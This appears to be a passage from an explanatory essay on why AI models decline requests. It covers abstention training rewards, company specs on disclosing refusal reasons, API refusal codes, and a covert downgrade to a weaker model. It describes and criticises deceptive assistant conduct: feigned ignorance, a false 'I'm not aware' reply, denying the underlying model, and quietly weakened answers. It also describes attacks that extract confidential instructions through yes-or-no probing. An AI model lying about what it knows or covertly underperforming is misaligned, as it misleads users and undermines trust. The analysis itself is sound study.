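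The model learned to explain why it abstained mostly from examples, not from the reward. Before reinforcement learning, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 4,600 sample replies with reasoning. When they skipped that stage, the model still abstained on 65 percent of unanswerable questions but gave the right reason on only 8.5 percent. With the examples but no reward for the reason, it gave the right one on 50 percent, only 5 points below the full method.

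Labeling the data takes a lot of work because each question must be marked as answerable or unanswerable, and each unanswerable one needs a written explanation of what is missing. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the explanations, so its mistakes become part of the standard. On two benchmarks that the trained model hadn't seen in training, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30 to 40 percent on one and from 82 to 91 percent on the other. Neither benchmark has reference explanations, so it isn't known whether the model still gives the right reason on unfamiliar material.

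The reward also doesn't account for ordinary ignorance, and it discourages the model from admitting it. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. A model trained this way should learn to point out flawed questions and guess on the rest. Liang and colleagues treat safety as out of scope, so the method has no way to handle a request that is both unanswerable and forbidden.

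### Rewards for admitting ignorance

Other methods from 2026 do reward a model for recognising its own limits, but they mostly grade whether it declines, not why. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that search for information. The reward for declining a question is roughly one minus the model's estimated chance of answering it correctly, so declining earns about 0.8 on a question the model gets right 20% of the time and about 0.1 on one it gets right 90% of the time. The reward for declining falls if the model declines more often than these estimates imply and rises if it declines too rarely. The labels have to be specific to the model, as in R-Tuning.

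*Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a paper on dynamic abstention, lets a model give up partway through its reasoning by writing a special marker. The marker ends the reply and earns a fixed reward that the developer chooses. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and giving up earns 0.7, the model should stop roughly when its chance of success falls below 70 percent. Among methods for declining from ignorance, this is the closest to the refusal token, but its single marker shows only that the model gave up, not why.

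A different paper with the same main title, *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), on futile reasoning, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Models rarely decline hard problems on their own, so at first there are few examples of declining to reinforce. The method therefore replaces the ending of each failed attempt with a refusal and a short summary of what the model tried, then adds the result to the training data with a score of 0. Because this is higher than the score for the wrong answer, training favours declining. The summary is useful to the user, but the reward doesn't depend on its accuracy.

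Rewards like these can also go wrong. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how training can collapse when a model can choose to decline. This can happen, for example, with the common method that Liang and colleagues used, which generates a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every reply in the group is "I don't know", they all score the same, and nothing pushes the model back towards answering. The paper proposes instead rewarding correct answers together with an accurate statement of confidence. A developer could then decide outside the model how much confidence an answer needs.

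On the policy side, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also uses two rewards, but applies them to different parts of one reply. One encourages the model to explore harmful possibilities in its written reasoning, and the other requires a safe final answer. In an example about blackmail, the model starts to work through the request in its reasoning and then turns to refusing it. The method needs a judgement of harm for each part, but no information about what the model knows. It may also make the written reasoning a poorer guide to why a model refused, since the rewards shape the reasoning as well as the answer.

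### What a reward for both kinds would need

A limited search found no method that rewards epistemic abstention and policy refusal separately in the same model. Such a method would need two independent marks on each reply, one for whether the model lacks the answer and one for whether a rule forbids giving it. A simple reward would give one point for the right decision and one for each correct mark. If asked for a private person's phone number that it doesn't know, a model that declined and marked only the rule would earn two of the three points. If each reply had only one mark, the model could never earn the third point, because one mark can't record both reasons. The marks could be hidden from the user so that the ignorance mark doesn't reveal whether the model has the number.

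The policy labels would be easy to reuse, but knowledge labels would be hardest to get for requests where both reasons might apply. For those requests, the developer would need attempted answers from a version of the model trained not to refuse, as in tests of hidden capability. A fair test would use entire topics left out of training, including some that usually get a policy mark and some that usually get a knowledge mark. Otherwise, the model could simply learn that chemistry questions usually get the first and questions about novels the second.

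Even correct marks on new topics would show only that the model had learned to predict the labels. A researcher could test whether the marks depend on the cause of a refusal by changing a cause that is already understood. When Ferrando and colleagues amplify a feature for unfamiliar names in Gemma 2, the model declines questions about famous people. If those refusals received the knowledge mark and not the policy mark, that would be good evidence that the marks reflect more than the wording of the request.

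## Rules and interfaces that disclose the reason

A model's label for its own refusal is only a prediction of the reason. Developers can also disclose the reason by writing rules about what an assistant must tell the user, or by having the software around the model report a refusal outside the text of the reply.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describe how each company's models should behave. OpenAI last updated the Model Spec in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarified how assistants should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but the notes don't include its wording. The OpenAI rules below come from the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), so the update may have changed some of them. In the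 table, an operator is a business that builds a product on the model.

| | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Admit that it is declining | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes |
| Give the reason | Usually optional | Optional |
| Express uncertainty | When it should affect what the user does | When relevant |
| Weaken an answer covertly | No, unless an operator explicitly requires it | No |
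| Keep an operator's instructions confidential | Yes, in rare cases by lying | Yes, but without lying |

Both companies let an assistant decline without giving its reason. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage saying that Claude doesn't have to explain why it is declining, but "should be transparent about the fact that it isn't helping".

Some of the replies approved in OpenAI's Model Spec are refusals that give no reason, including one to a user who asks how to grow more of a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample. But in another example, where a user asks why the assistant won't help write erotica, the approved reply cites OpenAI's policy, and "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" counts as a violation. The strictest rule applies when a country's laws force the assistant to leave out information. Each reply must then state what type of information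 is missing and why, without revealing it.

The rules on ignorance call for more openness. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Tests that grade answers only as right or wrong score the last three the same. OpenAI also says the assistant should mention the source of its uncertainty when that could matter, for example by adding "if my information is up to date". Anthropic asks Claude to say when it doesn't know something and to express no more or less confidence than it has.

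Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where its answer falls short. OpenAI illustrates its own rule with an operator that allows only metric units and a user who asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The assistant should say that it can't answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. Giving kilometres without comment counts as misleading the user. OpenAI makes an exception for instructions that an operator has explicitly marked confidential.

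### When OpenAI's rules call for feigned ignorance

In rare cases, OpenAI tells its models to feign ignorance. If any straightforward answer would reveal protected information, the assistant "should answer as if it did not know the information in the first place". OpenAI's order of preference is for the assistant to refuse, then to lie, and last to reveal the information.

In one example, a user lists steps for combining three chemicals and asks whether the assistant knows of any use for them, hoping to confirm that they make a weapon. The approved reply begins "I'm not aware of any such applications". OpenAI calls this a lie of omission, but the reply is false if the model recognises the weapon.

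OpenAI argues that a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose an assistant has a secret instruction and refuses only when a guess about it is right. Each question then gives an attacker a yes-or-no answer. If the attacker can ask whether the next word is in a particular half of a 50,000-word dictionary, and keep halving the words that remain, they can find it in at most 16 questions, because 2¹⁶ is 65,536. A 20-word instruction would take at most 320 questions.

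An assistant can often avoid both leaking confidential information and lying by refusing every question of that type, whether or not the guess is right. OpenAI approves of this when a user asks directly about the assistant's instructions. It works less well for questions that look ordinary, such as whether the assistant recognises a common phrase, because refusing them all would make it much less useful. OpenAI expects these cases to be extremely rare and forbids lying to protect instructions that are only implicitly confidential.

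The argument is weaker for the chemicals. An assistant could decline to assess any unfamiliar recipe of that kind, so its refusal would reveal nothing about this one. The false answer could also harm an honest user, who might take it to mean the mixture is safe.

Operators can also tell an assistant to feign ignorance. In another of OpenAI's examples, a company instructs its assistant, Fred, to say it doesn't know whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI counts "I'm not sure" as a compliant reply, but warns that using a model to mislead people may break OpenAI's usage policies. Anthropic is stricter. Claude may decline to reveal an operator's instructions or which model a product uses, but it shouldn't deny being Claude.

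### Whether models follow the documents

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always comply. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's tests for measuring how well its models follow the spec.

*SpecEval* (2025) is an outside audit of 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from published guidelines. It used the developers' own models as judges and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. This is a lenient test, since a judge from the same company may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging.

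A model could also follow a written guideline perfectly and still leave users with no idea why it had declined. One of the guidelines favoured short refusals without commentary.

### Signals outside the reply

Many businesses use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive replies. Each reply includes a code showing why the text stopped, and some codes mark a refusal.

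In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* described a code, "refusal", that appears when a separate safety filter interrupts a reply. The code came with no message, so the business had to write its own. Without one, a user might see a reply break off after a few words and assume the product had crashed. By June 2026, the document also described a field that gives the category of the refusal and an explanation.

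Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026), a third-party summary of Anthropic's documentation, lists four categories:

- cybersecurity;
- biology;
- building competing AI models;
- trying to extract the model's internal reasoning.

A program can use the category to give the user a more specific message or try another model. In an example from Anthropic, the record for a blocked cybersecurity request also includes a recommended alternative model. That recommendation appears only if the business has set up a fallback model and the fallback couldn't run.

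These signals identify the filter's decisions, not the model's. If the model itself writes "I can't help with that", the reply presumably ends with the same code as any finished answer, whether the reason is ignorance or policy. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI products, has separate codes for a content filter, a guardrail and a refusal, but none for missing knowledge. A refusal code is therefore good evidence that a policy filter intervened, but without one a business can't infer much about why the model declined.

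### Handing the request to a weaker model

A developer can also pass a risky request to a weaker model. The user gets an answer that doesn't look like a refusal, but a policy has limited how good it can be. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026.

According to Fortune (2026), users saw a notice when a cybersecurity or biology request went to a less powerful model. For some requests about developing advanced AI, however, the restriction was "not visible to the user". Claude still replied, but Anthropic limited its effectiveness. According to a second Fortune article (2026), these requests also went to a less capable model. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document, which few users were likely to read.

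This is hard to reconcile with Claude's constitution, which tells the model not to give a worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. The constitution covers Claude's own choices, and Anthropic might regard a safeguard it imposes as separate, but the user is misled either way. Someone who tested Fable 5 on AI research problems could have concluded that it was bad at them, when a policy was limiting its performance.

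Anthropic estimated that the hidden restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000. A few people could still be affected much more. If all of those requests came from one user in a thousand, and those users each sent an average number of requests, the restriction would affect 30 percent of their requests.

Anthropic argued that the safeguard avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms. Hiding the limit does make it harder for those people to notice and work around. But it also gives honest researchers unreliable help without warning, and critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. Anthropic changed course the day after the launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company would now openly hand such requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

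Notices also help users spot mistakes. When that article's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a switch to a weaker model, a problem Anthropic later fixed. Without a notice, the writer would have had no way to tell that the answer came from a different model.

Anthropic still hands some requests over to other models. According to its account of Fable 5's biology safeguards, smaller AI systems look for risky requests and send them to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a similar arrangement for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, in which some requests go to a less capable model and others are blocked.

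A hand-over between models can combine the two kinds of declining. Suppose Fable 5 knows the answer to a biology question, but a filter sends the question to a weaker model, which truthfully replies that it doesn't know. The weaker model declines from ignorance, but the user lacks the answer because of a policy. Without a notice of the hand-over, the user would probably conclude that Anthropic's best model doesn't know either.

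Some switches are meant to improve the response. In October 2025, OpenAI described sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models it considered better at handling them. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked, but this helps only users who suspect a switch.

### A design with three outputs

Anthropic's refusal code, category and explanation come close to a design that separates the decision, the type of reason and the detail. The system always reports the decision, normally reports the type and can withhold the detail. To cover both kinds of declining, it would also have to record missing knowledge and allow more than one reason.

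Suppose a guest asks a hotel's assistant what the hotel across the road is charging tonight. The operator has told the assistant not to discuss competitors' prices and to keep that instruction confidential. The assistant also has no access to current prices. The system could handle the request as follows:

1. Check the request against the developer's policies and the operator's instructions. One instruction forbids an answer.
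2. Check whether the assistant has the information. It doesn't.
3. Decline, and record both reasons.
4. Decide how much of the record to show the guest.

| Output | Private record | What the guest sees |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Declined in full | "I can't give you that hotel's prices." |
| Type of reason | Operator's rule; missing information | "This service doesn't cover other hotels." |
| Detail | The instruction about competitors; no price search connected | Nothing |

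The guest learns that rephrasing the question won't help and can check the other hotel's website. The operator can see that connecting a price search wouldn't produce an answer unless it also changed its instruction. An evaluator with access to the record could count the two reasons separately instead of guessing from the reply.

Confidentiality makes the second output less informative. The label "operator's rule" would confirm to the guest that an instruction exists, which the Model Spec tells assistants to avoid when the instruction is confidential. "This service doesn't cover other hotels" is true, but the guest can't tell from it whether the reason is a rule or a missing feature. An operator that doesn't need to keep the rule confidential could let the assistant name it.

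The type of reason given for declining can also reveal whether the model has the information, as with the private phone number discussed earlier. Whenever a rule forbids an answer, the system should therefore show the same message whether or not the model has the information.

Attackers could also learn from the categories. If a system reports only whether it declined, each attempt gives an attacker at most one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question). An ordinary answer and four categories of refusal make five possible outcomes, which raises the maximum to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The practical gain is probably smaller, because someone who asks about a pathogen already knows that the topic is biology. Categories would help an attacker most with long requests that mix topics, by showing which part triggered the filter. A developer could limit this by showing broad categories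 to the public and finer ones only to businesses it has vetted.

The most serious problem is false precision. When a separate filter blocks a request, the system can record which filter intervened, although the filter may have been wrong, as it was about protein. When the model declines, the system may have only the model's explanation, which can be plausible but unrelated to the actual cause of the refusal. Even a fairly accurate label could mislead. If 90 of 100 refusals are due to policy and 10 to ignorance, and the model labels 90 percent of each kind correctly, it will attribute 18 refusals to ignorance, 9 of them wrongly.

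The record should therefore include the source of each reason, such as a filter, a check of the operator's instructions or the model's own account. If there is no evidence for a reason, the record should list it as unknown. The user could then see "I can't answer that, and I can't tell you reliably why". This is less satisfying than a specific reason, but it doesn't overstate what is known.
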